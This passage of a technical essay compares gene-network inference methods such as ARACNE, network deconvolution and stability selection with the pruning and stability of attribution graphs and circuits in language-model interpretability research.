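where *I* is mutual information. Whatever C reveals about A has to come through B, and information can get lost on the way but can't increase. *minet*, the description of a software package for inferring gene networks, gives the procedure:

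1. Calculate the mutual information of every pair of genes.
2. Delete every edge below a fixed threshold.
3. In each remaining triangle, delete the weakest edge if it is weaker than the next weakest by more than a set tolerance.

Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8, B and C have a correlation of 0.5, and A affects C only through B. The correlation between A and C is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If A also has a direct effect of 0.2 on C, the three form a true feed-forward loop, and the correlation with C rises to 0.60 for A and 0.66 for B. For normally distributed variables, the mutual information in bits is −½ log₂(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation.

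| Mutual information (bits) | A–B | B–C | A–C | Gap between the two weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain only | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Chain and direct effect | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

With no tolerance, ARACNE deletes the A–C edge in both cases, correctly in the chain and wrongly in the loop. The error in the loop doesn't depend on the numbers I chose, because every triangle has a weakest edge unless two tie for weakest. The rule therefore removes one true edge from any feed-forward loop that reaches the third step with all three edges.

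The tolerance is a poor remedy because, at 0.1 bits, it would keep both the true edge in the example and the false one. *Comparison of co-expression measures* suggests setting it according to the uncertainty of the mutual information estimates and lowering it as the number of samples grows, so it mainly allows for measurement error. *Microglia recapitulate a hematopoietic master regulator network*, a study of immune cells in the ageing brain, describes a scale on which 0 removes an edge from every triangle and 1 removes none. The recommended values are between 0 and 0.15, and the study used 0.1.

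The microglia study also gave ARACNE a list of 2,001 known transcription factors. With this list, the algorithm can't delete an edge between a transcription factor and its target in favour of an edge between two genes that are not transcription factors. This prevents some mistaken deletions, but it doesn't protect a feed-forward loop in which both A and B are transcription factors.

According to *minet*, ARACNE is guaranteed to recover the original network if the network is a tree, all interactions are between pairs, and the mutual information values are exact. A tree has no closed loops, so none of its true edges can form a triangle. Real gene networks aren't trees. Even the five-node lactose network isn't one, because CRP and LacI both connect to *lacZ* and *lacY*, and those four edges form a closed loop.

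ARACNE seems to miss real edges more often than it adds false ones. *From correlation to causation*, a review of methods for studying metabolites (the small molecules that cells make and break down), reports that ARACNE produced extremely sparse networks in one comparison, and that other algorithms also found most of the edges it kept. This makes it a reasonable way to choose a short list of edges to test in the laboratory, but unsuitable for counting feed-forward loops, because it would have deleted edges from many of them.

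### Network deconvolution

ARACNE considers only indirect routes of two steps, one triangle at a time. Feizi, Marbach and colleagues, in *Network deconvolution as a general method to distinguish direct dependencies in networks* (2013, corrected in 2015), proposed a way to remove routes of every length at once. They assume that the observed links are the direct links plus all the longer paths:

*G*_obs = *G*_dir + *G*_dir² + *G*_dir³ + …

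Here *G*_dir is a table of the direct link strengths. Its square contains, for each pair of nodes, the sum over all two-step routes of the product of the two strengths. Its cube does the same for three-step routes, and so on. The series works like the sum *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r* / (1 − *r*) for ordinary numbers, and gives

*G*_obs = *G*_dir (*I* − *G*_dir)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. Solving for the direct links gives

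*G*_dir = *G*_obs (*I* + *G*_obs)⁻¹

In the earlier chain from A to B to C, the directed effects are 0.8 and 0.5, so the indirect effect of A on C is 0.4. No route in this network has more than two steps, so the formula reduces to *G*_obs − *G*_obs², and the direct link from A to C is 0.4 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0. The method removes the indirect edge and leaves the other two unchanged.

If the researcher measures the total effect of A on C as 0.5 instead of 0.4, the formula gives a direct effect of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The entire measurement error becomes a false A–C edge that looks just like a weak real one. An error elsewhere in the chain can also create a false edge. For example, if the A–B effect is measured as 0.7, the formula gives a false A–C edge of 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05.

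This version of the method requires the direction of each effect. *Combining Mendelian randomization and network deconvolution for inference of causal networks* obtains directed effects by using inherited genetic differences as natural experiments, then applies the formula. It follows Feizi and colleagues in setting each variable's effect on itself to zero, and notes that this is correct only if the network has no cycles. According to *MR2G*, a 2026 method for the same kind of data, the series adds up to a finite number only if every eigenvalue of *G*_dir is smaller than 1 in magnitude. Eigenvalues measure how much a matrix stretches things when it is applied repeatedly, so with larger ones the contributions of longer paths would not die away.

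### Deconvolving correlations

Gene activity data usually supply correlations or mutual information, which have no direction. A link from A to B therefore also counts as one from B to A, so the series includes paths that go back and forth. If I treat the chain's values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 as correlations, the formula still gives exactly zero for A–C. But it gives 2.22 for A–B and 0.67 for B–C, which are large enough to make the original series diverge.

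Feizi and colleagues therefore shrink the observed matrix first. Multiplying every correlation in the example by 0.5 prevents divergence, and the formula then gives 0.45 for A–B, 0.22 for B–C and 0.13 for A–C. The false A–C edge returns, but its strength has dropped from 80 percent of the B–C edge's to 59 percent, so the method improves the ranking without removing the edge.

Gerritse (2018), in *Network Deconvolution*, a master's thesis, explains why the unscaled formula finds the zero. For correlations, *I* + *G*_obs is just the full correlation matrix, and the formula can be rewritten as

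*G*_dir = *I* − (*I* + *G*_obs)⁻¹

The inverse of a correlation matrix is called the precision matrix. A zero in it means that two variables have no linear association once all the others are held fixed. Unscaled network deconvolution gives the same links as the precision matrix, with the signs reversed.

It also makes the same mistakes. Suppose X and Z are independent and both affect Y, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with Y. The observed correlation between X and Z is correctly zero. The unscaled formula gives 1.0 for each true link and −0.5 for X–Z, so it adds a false edge. This happens because X and Z are associated among samples with the same value of Y. If Y is high and X is low, Z is probably high. ARACNE would not propose this edge, because X and Z share no information.

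### The dispute over network deconvolution

In 2014, the computational biologist Lior Pachter and his student Nicolas Bray attacked the paper in a series of blog posts. According to *Lior Pachter, biological networks, and the future of science*, a post by the bioinformatics company Seven Bridges, they alleged that the methods were not reproducible, that the mathematics was different from what the paper claimed and less generally useful, and that someone had deceptively and silently changed a supplementary figure. Feizi and colleagues replied publicly, and Pachter and Bray answered them.

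In April 2015, Feizi and colleagues published a correction to six numbers. They had scaled by the largest eigenvalue of the observed network, but their equation uses the largest eigenvalue of the direct network.

| Result | First reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over correlation and mutual information, DREAM5 overall | 59% | 66% |
| The same, on the simulated network | 53% | 61% |
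| Improvement over ARACNE in DREAM5 | 75% | 87% |
| Improvement over the DREAM5 consensus network | 22% | 25% |
| Separation of interacting from non-interacting parts of a protein | 15% | 22% |
| Agreement with known strengths of scientific collaborations (*R*²) | 0.76 | 0.74 |

They said the method performs better than they had reported, which is true of every number except the last. They also added a figure panel showing how robust performance in DREAM5 was to different scaling parameters.

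The correction supports part of the complaint about reproducibility, because anyone who followed the published equation would have obtained different numbers. It isn't evidence that the method works worse than claimed, and it doesn't address the allegation of deception.

Gerritse's thesis is more useful on the complaint about the mathematics. The original paper had not compared network deconvolution with the precision matrix or other standard ways of finding direct links. Gerritse did, and all the methods gave similar results on real data. On simulated data, network deconvolution did better than the precision matrix, especially when the true network was dense. The two methods differ only in the scaling, which has the same effect as assuming some measurement error and pulls the estimates towards zero. The same scaling also improved partial correlation, another standard method. Much of the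 benefit thus seems to come from the scaling, which had looked like a technicality, and less from subtracting longer paths.

The choice of scaling can also remove true edges. *Graph reconstruction using covariance-based methods* shows that in a chain of four nodes, certain scaling values set a true direct edge to exactly zero while the indirect edges remain.

Barzel and Barabási published a related method for reconstructing networks in the same journal in 2013. *Silence on the relevant literature and errors in implementation* (Cho, Cosentino and colleagues, 2015) showed that their method was a variant of an older one called modular response analysis, and that their implementation contained errors. This letter appeared in the same issue as the correction by Feizi and colleagues.

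The Seven Bridges post suggested that much of the argument about Pachter was about his manners because few readers could judge the science, and its writer admitted to being unable to judge it either. The work required knowledge of gene regulation, statistics and graph theory. Interpretability requires a similar mix of skills, so it helps that Ameisen and colleagues published pseudocode for their pruning algorithm. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) later released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that uses the same algorithm, so anyone can run it and compare the results.

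### The same series in attribution graphs

In an attribution graph, the direct edges are known and the total influence has to be calculated. Ameisen and colleagues do this with the same series as Feizi and colleagues, in the opposite direction. With bold letters for matrices, to keep them apart from the nodes A and B, their formula is

**B** = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ − **I**

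where **A** contains the direct edges and **B** the total influence of each node on every other. For the chain with weights 0.8 and 0.5, the entry of **B** for A and C is 0.4. If there were also a direct A–C edge of 0.1, the entry would be 0.5, and nobody would have to work out which part was direct.

Going in this direction avoids most of the biologists' difficulties. Nobody measures the total influence, so an error in it can't create a false edge. A feature can receive input only from earlier layers, so the series ends at the longest path in the graph and always has a finite sum without scaling.

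Before applying the formula, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge weight by its absolute value and divide the inputs to each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. A weight of 0.8 from A to B then means that A supplies 80 percent of the input to B, ignoring signs. Each node's influence score is its total influence on the output nodes, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each output.

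Stopping the series early shows how much influence travels by short paths. Ameisen and colleagues used this to compare transcoders. They found that the average path length from prompt to output was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

### Pruning in two steps

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges:

1. Calculate every node's influence score and sort the nodes from highest to lowest.
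2. Keep nodes from the top of the list until they account for 80 percent of the summed scores, and delete the rest.
3. Recalculate the influence scores in the smaller graph.
4. Score each edge as its share of the target's input, multiplied by the target's influence score. An output node's own probability serves as its score.
5. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98 percent of the total.

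Pruning usually reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. In *circuit-tracer*, users set their own thresholds, and the example in the paper uses 80 percent for nodes and 95 percent for edges.

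Pruning by total influence can keep a feature that has no direct edge to the output. Ameisen and colleagues tested this choice on 20 prompts by suppressing every feature in turn. The influence score predicted the change in the model's output better than the direct edge weight did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

The 80 percent is a share of summed scores, which count some influence several times. In a chain from A to B to C, for example, both A and B receive credit for the same path. The 80 percent is therefore not the share of the output that the graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues say only that the thresholds correspond very roughly to the percentage of influence kept, and they use completeness and replacement to better measure what a graph explains.

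### Completeness and replacement scores

In the completeness score, each node counts in proportion to its influence:

completeness = Σ *s*(*t*) × (1 − *e*(*t*)) / Σ *s*(*t*)

where *s*(*t*) is the influence score of node *t*, and *e*(*t*) is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. The sums cover the features and outputs. The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output.

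Suppose an output receives 90 percent of its input from one feature and 10 percent from an error node. The feature receives half its input from a token in the prompt and half from another error node. The output has an influence score of 1 and the feature has a score of 0.9.

- completeness = (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.9) = 0.71
- replacement = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

The replacement score is lower because half of what activated the feature is unknown. The difference can be larger on longer paths, since each error along the way reduces the replacement score further.

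After pruning, Ameisen and colleagues count the deleted nodes as errors and calculate the scores again. They report these results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04, while pruning from 55 to 27 removes only 28 and lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. The default of 0.80 is already in the part of the table where the loss per node is high. That default makes sense for a graph that someone has to read in full, but an analyst checking for a particular mechanism would do better to start by searching the 137-node or 236-node graph.

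The 0.30 missing from a completeness score of 0.70 also has two sources. Part of it is activity that the transcoder failed to reproduce, which no pruning threshold can recover. The rest comes from features the analyst chose to leave out. Comparing the scores before and after pruning separates the two.

### What absolute values hide

A feature that receives +5 from one node and −4 from another has a net input of 1. When shares are computed from absolute values, the nodes supply 5/9 and 4/9 of the input, or 56 and 44 percent. A feature with inputs of +5 and +4 has a net input of 9 but the same shares, so the pruning algorithm treats the two features identically.

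The two features respond very differently to an intervention. Removing the −4 input raises the first feature's total input from 1 to 5, while removing the +4 input lowers the second feature's total from 9 to 5. Removing the +5 input leaves the first feature with −4, which switches it off, but the second still has 4.

Absolute values are still useful because dividing by the net input would give shares of 500 and −400 percent, and multiplying such numbers along a path could produce enormous influence scores. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but then the +5 would get a 100 percent share and the suppressing node would get none. Absolute values keep a strong inhibitor in the graph, but they can also give a high influence score to a node that makes almost no difference to the output because its positive and negative effects cancel out.

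Pruning is more likely to remove inhibition that is spread over many nodes. If the −4 came from 40 nodes at −0.1 each, each edge would have a share of only 1.1 percent, and pruning could delete all 40 while keeping the +5. The reader would then see a single strong input to a barely active feature, with no sign of the inhibition.

### Global and local thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues use a global threshold, ranking all the edges in one list. An edge into a node with little influence on the output therefore scores low, even if it supplies nearly all of that node's input. A local threshold compares each edge with the other edges of the same node.

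The best-known local method is the disparity filter, which Ángeles Serrano, Marián Boguñá and Alessandro Vespignani introduced in 2009 for networks with weighted edges. It asks how surprising an edge's share would be if the node's total weight had been divided at random, like a stick broken at random points. For a node with *k* edges, the probability that a given edge gets a share of at least *x* is

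*p* = (1 − *x*)^(*k* − 1)

The filter keeps the edge if *p* is below a chosen level, such as 0.05. For a node with ten inputs, it keeps an edge that supplies 40 percent of the total input (*p* = 0.6⁹ = 0.01) and removes one that supplies 20 percent (*p* = 0.8⁹ = 0.13).

The filter would be easy to apply to an attribution graph, since the pruning algorithm already calculates the shares. It can give a quite different ranking. In this invented example, each target has 50 inputs:

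| Edge | Share of target's input | Target's influence score | Global score | Disparity *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature U to the output | 3% | 1 | 0.030 | 0.22 |
| Feature W to feature V | 90% | 0.02 | 0.018 | below 0.001 |

The global ranking puts the small input to the output first, while the disparity filter deletes that edge and keeps the one that explains why V is active. The global threshold is therefore better for finding what produced the answer, and the disparity filter, which is local, is better for finding the cause of an unexpected feature.

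The disparity filter can delete all of a node's inputs. If a node has two inputs, with shares of 60 and 40 percent, neither is surprising by this test, and the filter can delete both. The original version keeps an edge that passes the test at either end, which may save one of them. A feature that depends on hundreds of small, similar inputs can also lose them all and appear to have no cause. The result also depends on how finely the transcoder divides its features. Suppose a node has 10 inputs, one of which has a 40 percent share and a *p* of 0.01. If a larger transcoder split that input into two features with 20 percent each, the node would have 11 inputs, *p* would rise to 0.11 for each of the two, and the filter would delete both edges. A low *p* means only that an edge is large compared with its neighbours. It doesn't mean that the edge is more likely to be real, as it might with noisy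 gene data, because the edges of an attribution graph are exact.

### Reporting what was discarded

Since the thresholds are a matter of choice, a pruned graph should come with enough information for a reader to judge what the choice removed. I would ask for:

- the node and edge thresholds, and the number of nodes and edges before and after pruning
- the completeness and replacement scores before and after
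- the output tokens that the graph covers, since a feature's influence score depends on them
- for each important node, the total positive and total negative input from deleted edges

The totals take little computation and would show the 40 small inhibitors in the earlier example as a single discarded input of −4. An interface could draw the totals as two extra nodes, much as it already draws error nodes. Running the pruning at a second threshold would also help, for the same reason that Feizi and colleagues added a panel on their scaling parameter.

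Researchers usually prune a graph once more, by hand, before publishing it as a diagram. Ameisen and colleagues draw simplified graphs that show the parts they consider most noteworthy. They deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified graphs explain, because the graphs often omit necessary but dull features, such as one that recognises a math problem. Omitting such features is sensible when explaining a mechanism to readers. In an audit, though, the person who decides which features are dull may not yet know what the model is doing, so the diagram should come with the full pruned graph and a list of the most influential features that the diagram omits.

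## Testing whether the graph is stable

A biologist who repeats a study with new samples usually gets a somewhat different gene network. Many groups therefore rerun their analysis on varied data and keep the edges that recur. An attribution graph is the same every time for a given prompt, transcoder and pruning threshold, but the researcher chooses all three, and recent studies of language models have found that such choices can change a graph greatly.

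### Why too few samples give unstable networks

Gene activity studies usually have far more genes than samples. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008; journal version 2010) includes an example with 4,088 genes of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* and only 115 samples. The aim is to find the genes whose activity predicts how fast the bacteria make vitamin B2. A linear model has 4,088 unknown coefficients and 115 equations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly.

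A common remedy is the lasso, a regression method whose penalty on coefficient size sets most coefficients to zero. But some irrelevant genes will correlate with vitamin production by chance, and the lasso can't distinguish these from the relevant ones. With 115 samples, the chance correlation of any one irrelevant gene is usually below 0.1. Among 4,000 independent irrelevant genes, the largest would be about 0.34, which is strong enough that the lasso could select that gene over a relevant one. A new set of 115 samples would have chance correlations just as strong, but with different genes.

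Meinshausen and Bühlmann left the readings of six genes unchanged and shuffled those of the other 4,082 across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could no longer be informative. They chose the strength of the lasso's penalty by cross-validation, which picks the value whose model best predicts samples held back from the fitting. The resulting model included 14 of the shuffled genes.

Correlated regulators are a second cause of instability. If two transcription factors rise and fall together, a small change in the data can determine which one the algorithm picks.

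### The bootstrap and stability selection

The bootstrap is a general way to measure how much a result depends on the particular samples in a study. The analyst draws as many samples as the study has, at random and with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37 percent don't appear at all. The analyst repeats the whole inference on many such datasets and scores each edge by the share of runs in which it appears. *Inferring gene-regulatory networks using epigenomic priors* uses a variant that gives each sample a random weight, because repeated samples caused computational problems for random forests, the type of model behind GENIE3. Some of the regulators the paper had inferred for the gene *PRR7* were not robust, and it names correlated regulators as a likely cause.

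Stability selection is similar but comes with a limit on the expected number of errors. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the samples, without replacement.
2. Run a selection method such as the lasso on that half, and record which variables it picks.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the variables that the method picked in at least a fraction π of the runs, where π is usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

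Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, under two assumptions,

*E*(*V*) ≤ *q*² / ((2π − 1) *p*)

where *V* is the number of irrelevant variables that end up in the final list, *q* is the average number of variables picked per run, and *p* is the number of candidates. With 4,088 candidates, 50 picks per run and a π of 0.9, the bound is 2,500 / (0.8 × 4,088) = 0.76, so the analyst should expect less than one false selection. Lowering π to 0.6 raises the bound to 3.1. Doubling the number of picks per run quadruples it.

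The first assumption is that irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change how the method selects them. The second is that the method does no worse than random guessing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider the second harmless but concede that the first is not guaranteed to hold for real data. Gene data probably violate it, since an irrelevant gene that closely tracks a real regulator is much more likely to be selected than one that doesn't. Even so, Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the bound worked well in their tests on real data. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) adds that the proof requires subsamples of half the data, so larger subsamples need a different bound.

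In *Variable selection with error control* (2011), Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth proposed a version that splits the data into two halves and uses both. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), their bounds need neither assumption. But the bounds limit only the number of selected variables that the method would rarely pick from half the data, so a false edge that it picks nearly every time doesn't count as an error.

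In the vitamin example, only three of the six unshuffled genes stood out with the lasso alone, but at least four did with stability selection. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann also varied the penalty on each gene at random, all six ranked above every shuffled gene. They then applied the method to a network of 160 genes with 12,720 possible edges, and set it to allow at most 30 false edges on average. When they shuffled every gene separately to remove all true edges, the method selected very few edges or none.

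### Errors that survive resampling

*TIGRESS* applies stability selection to gene networks. For each target gene, the algorithm randomly splits the samples in half, multiplies the transcription factors' readings by random numbers, and adds transcription factors to a linear model one at a time. It repeats this at least a thousand times. The original score for an edge is the share of runs in which the transcription factor was among the first *L* added.

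That score ignores the order of the picks. If *L* is 5, a factor that always comes first and a factor that always comes fifth both score 1. The developers therefore introduced a second score, which averages the share of runs in which the factor came first, in the top two, and so on up to the top five. The factor that always comes first still scores 1, but the one that always comes fifth scores 0.2. The new score did better in their tests and was less sensitive to the choice of *L*.

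When tuned on the simulated DREAM5 network, TIGRESS had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.320 on that network, compared with 0.291 for GENIE3. With the same settings, it reached only 0.066 on *E. coli* and 0.020 on yeast, no better than the untuned version.

The developers examined the false edges in *E. coli*. Most of those near the top of the list joined genes two steps apart in the reference network, usually genes that shared a regulator. If A regulates both B and C, TIGRESS tends to add an edge from B to C, creating a false feed-forward loop. Some of these edges may be real but missing from the reference network. Resampling can't remove the false ones, because the shared regulator makes B and C correlate in every half of the data. A high score is therefore good evidence that an edge isn't due to a few unusual samples, but weak evidence that the edge is direct, or even real.

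### How well single-cell networks reproduce

A harder test is to infer the network again from another laboratory's data. In *Evaluating the Reproducibility of Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Inference Algorithms*, Kang, Thieffry and Cantini (2021) ran several methods on pairs of independent datasets from the same type of human tissue and kept the top 100,000 links from each inferred network. The table gives the results for GENIE3, the most reproducible method overall at that cutoff. The last column converts them to Jaccard overlap, the number of links the two networks share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

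| Tissue | Cells in the two datasets | Shared links | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 20,091 and 20,009 | 45.9% | 0.30 |
| Blood and blood-forming cells, five types | 101,935 and 12,046 in total | 26–56% | 0.15–0.39 |
| T cells from bowel tumours | 10,805 and 35 | 3% | 0.02 |

Even with 20,000 cells in each retina dataset, more than half the links in one network were missing from the other. The T cell result shows the effect of having one very small dataset. When Kang and colleagues kept only the top 100 to 1,000 links, CLR and a faster method related to GENIE3 were more reproducible than GENIE3, so which method is most stable depends on the cutoff.

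Reproducible links weren't necessarily correct, because two laboratories that use the same algorithm will repeat its mistakes. In the retina, the method that agreed best with known regulation had only 1 percent of its links confirmed by one reference and 4.2 percent by another, though gaps in the references partly explain these low figures.

In *Identifying reproducible transcription regulator coexpression patterns with single cell transcriptomics*, Morin, Chu and Pavlidis (2025) assembled 120 human and 103 mouse datasets, with more than 28 million cells. For each regulator, they looked for the genes whose activity was most consistently coordinated with its own across the datasets. This method favours relationships that hold in many kinds of cell over those specific to one.

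### Four sources of variation in a model's graph

An interpretability researcher can vary at least four things:

| Source of variation | How to test it | Nearest equivalent in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Use other examples of the same task | New samples from the same tissue |
| Wording | Phrase the same request differently | Slightly different growth conditions |
| Analyst settings | Change the pruning thresholds or the method's options | Another cutoff or algorithm |
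| Transcoder | Retrain it from another random start, or at another size | None, because the genes are fixed |

When graphs vary with the prompt or its wording, the variation may reflect a real difference in the model's computation. If the model handles two phrasings by different mechanisms, their graphs should differ. Variation caused by the analyst's settings or the transcoder can't reflect such a difference, because the model performed the same computation each time.

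### CIRCUS and the choice of pruning settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, adapts stability selection to attribution graphs. The method calculates one graph, prunes it under *B* different settings, and gives each edge *e* the score

*s*(*e*) = (1/*B*) Σ 1[*e* ∈ *E*⁽ᵇ⁾]

where *E*⁽ᵇ⁾ is the set of edges that survive setting *b*, and the bracket counts 1 if the edge is in that set and 0 if not. The score is thus the share of settings under which the edge survives. Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls edges that survive at least half the settings "contingent" and the rest "noise".

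The settings must not be nested, because the edges common to all of them would then be just the ones the strictest setting keeps. If a strict setting keeps edges 1 and 2, a medium one keeps 1, 2 and 3, and a loose one keeps all four edges, the consensus is 1 and 2. If instead one setting keeps edges 1, 2 and 3 and another keeps 1, 3 and 4, the consensus is 1 and 3, which neither setting produced alone. Parekh gets non-nested settings by moving the two pruning thresholds in opposite directions. Thresholds of 60 percent for nodes and 99 percent for edges keep few nodes but many of the edges between them, while thresholds of 90 and 95 percent keep more nodes but fewer of the edges between them.

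Parekh tested this on short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. Across nine non-nested pruning settings, the average Jaccard overlap between two pruned versions of the same Gemma graph was 0.33. Two analysts using the same model, prompt and transcoder could therefore publish graphs that share only a third of their combined edges. The extra pruning took 0.19 seconds per graph, so there is little reason to skip it.

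Parekh used activation patching on 20 prompts to test whether the consensus affects the model's output. This means copying the activity of certain nodes from a run on one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different answer, then measuring how far the output moves towards the first prompt's answer. Patching the consensus nodes moved it by 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that survived at least one setting.

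A third comparison, using nodes with influence scores similar to those of the consensus nodes, gave only 1.6, which is strangely lower than the result for random nodes. The matching may have been poor, since few equally influential nodes would be left outside the consensus. It is also unclear which settings this test used. An appendix lists the gap of 17.8 between 19.4 and 1.6 among results for three settings, and elsewhere describes the three-setting runs as nested. If the patching test used those runs, it tested the strictest pruning rather than a real consensus.

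### Stable edges are mostly strong edges

In a larger grid of 25 settings, the edges that survived every time had, on average, about 70 times the influence of those that survived only once. This is almost inevitable, because changing the thresholds only moves the cutoffs in the pruning algorithm's influence rankings, so anything near the top survives. The DREAM5 consensus network, by contrast, combined different types of method that made different mistakes.

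Parekh reports that the consensus retained more influence than an equal number of top-ranked edges on 47 of 50 Gemma prompts. But it retained more than an equal number of randomly drawn edges on only 37, which is hard to explain. The random edges came from the union of all the pruned versions, which is about 40 times larger than the consensus, so by the paper's definition of influence they should have retained about a fortieth of it, while the consensus retained 81 percent. Until someone explains that result, the comparison with top-ranked edges is weak evidence too.

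The rank correlation between an edge's stability across thresholds and the effect of ablating it (removing its contribution) was only 0.29, so stability is a poor guide to which edges matter most. It is more useful as a warning, and an analyst whose conclusion depends on an edge that disappears when the node threshold changes from 80 to 70 percent should say so.

The scores also have no error bound, as Parekh points out, because a fixed list of settings isn't a random sample. The study used many prompts but built a separate consensus for each one, with the same transcoder throughout, so it doesn't show whether an edge would remain if the prompt, wording or transcoder changed.

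### New prompts for the same task

Evidence on prompts and wording comes from circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of the model that accounts for its behaviour on a whole task. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, so everyone starts with the same set of nodes. To score an edge, researchers run the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version with a different answer, replace what the edge carries in the first run with what it carried in the second, and measure the change in the output. They average these scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. Computing the scores exactly takes separate runs for every edge, so many researchers use edge attribution patching, which estimates all the scores at once from gradients.

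In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first released in 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested how stable the resulting circuits are. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: making a verb agree with its subject, continuing a date range with a later year, and indirect object identification, where the model reads something like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

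| What varied | Mean Jaccard overlap | Range over models and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples of the prompts | 0.56 | 0.33–1.00 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.51–1.00 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.64–0.89 |

A bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts, which could explain why reusing the same prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones. Méloux and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that circuits depend heavily on which prompts a limited dataset contains.

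Part of the variation comes from the model. Even when calculated exactly, an edge's score in GPT-2 small typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. The gradient approximation increased this variation, often to more than the average. Edges with average scores near the cutoff can therefore easily move in or out of the circuit.

The method's settings also had large effects. On the date task, two configurations gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size partly explains this, since it limits the overlap to at most 0.36. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues combined many settings to produce 330 circuits for the same task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared, and only seven appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits, so agreement was far higher on which edges to leave out than on which to include.

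They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their own eight combinations of model and task meets this standard.

### Instability and non-identifiability

More data might not settle which circuit is right. Suppose a model computes an answer along two separate paths, either of which is enough. One researcher reports the first path and another reports the second. Both circuits reproduce the output, so no number of further prompts will show which is *the* circuit. This problem is called non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data can't determine a unique explanation. The same group argued in an earlier paper that several incompatible explanations can meet the field's usual criteria.

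Méloux and colleagues distinguish non-identifiability from the instability they measured. We would expect unstable circuits if the true circuit isn't identifiable, but a small dataset or a noisy approximation could also produce them. An analyst can distinguish these causes to some extent by adding prompts and scoring edges more accurately. If the overlap rises towards 1, the problem was noise. If the results settle into two or three distinct circuits, the model may have redundant mechanisms, and the report should describe all of them.

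### Different wording, different circuits

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, June 2026) separates three kinds of variance. The first comes from drawing new prompts, and Wu and colleagues reduce it with a better way to score edges. The usual method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the real one in small steps and averages the gradient over the steps. Suppose an edge's activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and to 1 in the second, and the output's gradient is 1 in the first step and 5 in the second. The edge contributes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The usual method weights the steps equally, so it multiplies the average gradient of 3 by the total activation change of 1 and gets 3. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step, which gives the correct 1.4. Their circuits overlapped at least as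 much as those from the usual method.

The second kind comes from wording. Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 subject-verb prompts from templates such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and found the circuit for each one separately. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between the groups.

The studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues averaged over a dataset before choosing edges, which can hide differences between individual prompts. They also didn't test paraphrases on the subject-verb task, where the two groups appeared. But Wu and colleagues found that circuits depended on the template in the other tasks too, so the choice of task doesn't fully explain the difference.

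They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. This goes further than their evidence, since countless phrasings may still use only a few circuits, as the two groups suggest. In practice, averaging over phrasings that use different mechanisms can produce a circuit that describes none of them well. An attribution graph avoids that problem because it covers a single prompt, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism when a user asks the question another way.

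The third kind is variation in how well a circuit reproduces the model on individual prompts, and Wu and colleagues consider it mostly harmless. The usual score divides the circuit's error by the size of the model's response. An error of 0.04 gives a score of 0.08 if the response is 0.5, and a score of 4 if the response is 0.01. The worst scores therefore tend to come from prompts on which the model barely responds.

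### When the settings change the conclusion

Two analysts could find different edges and still draw the same conclusion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small with the indirect object task. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document, among other things, "the general logic of the AI system". Mahale wrote a fixed program that turns any circuit into a short statement of this kind. The program reports whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

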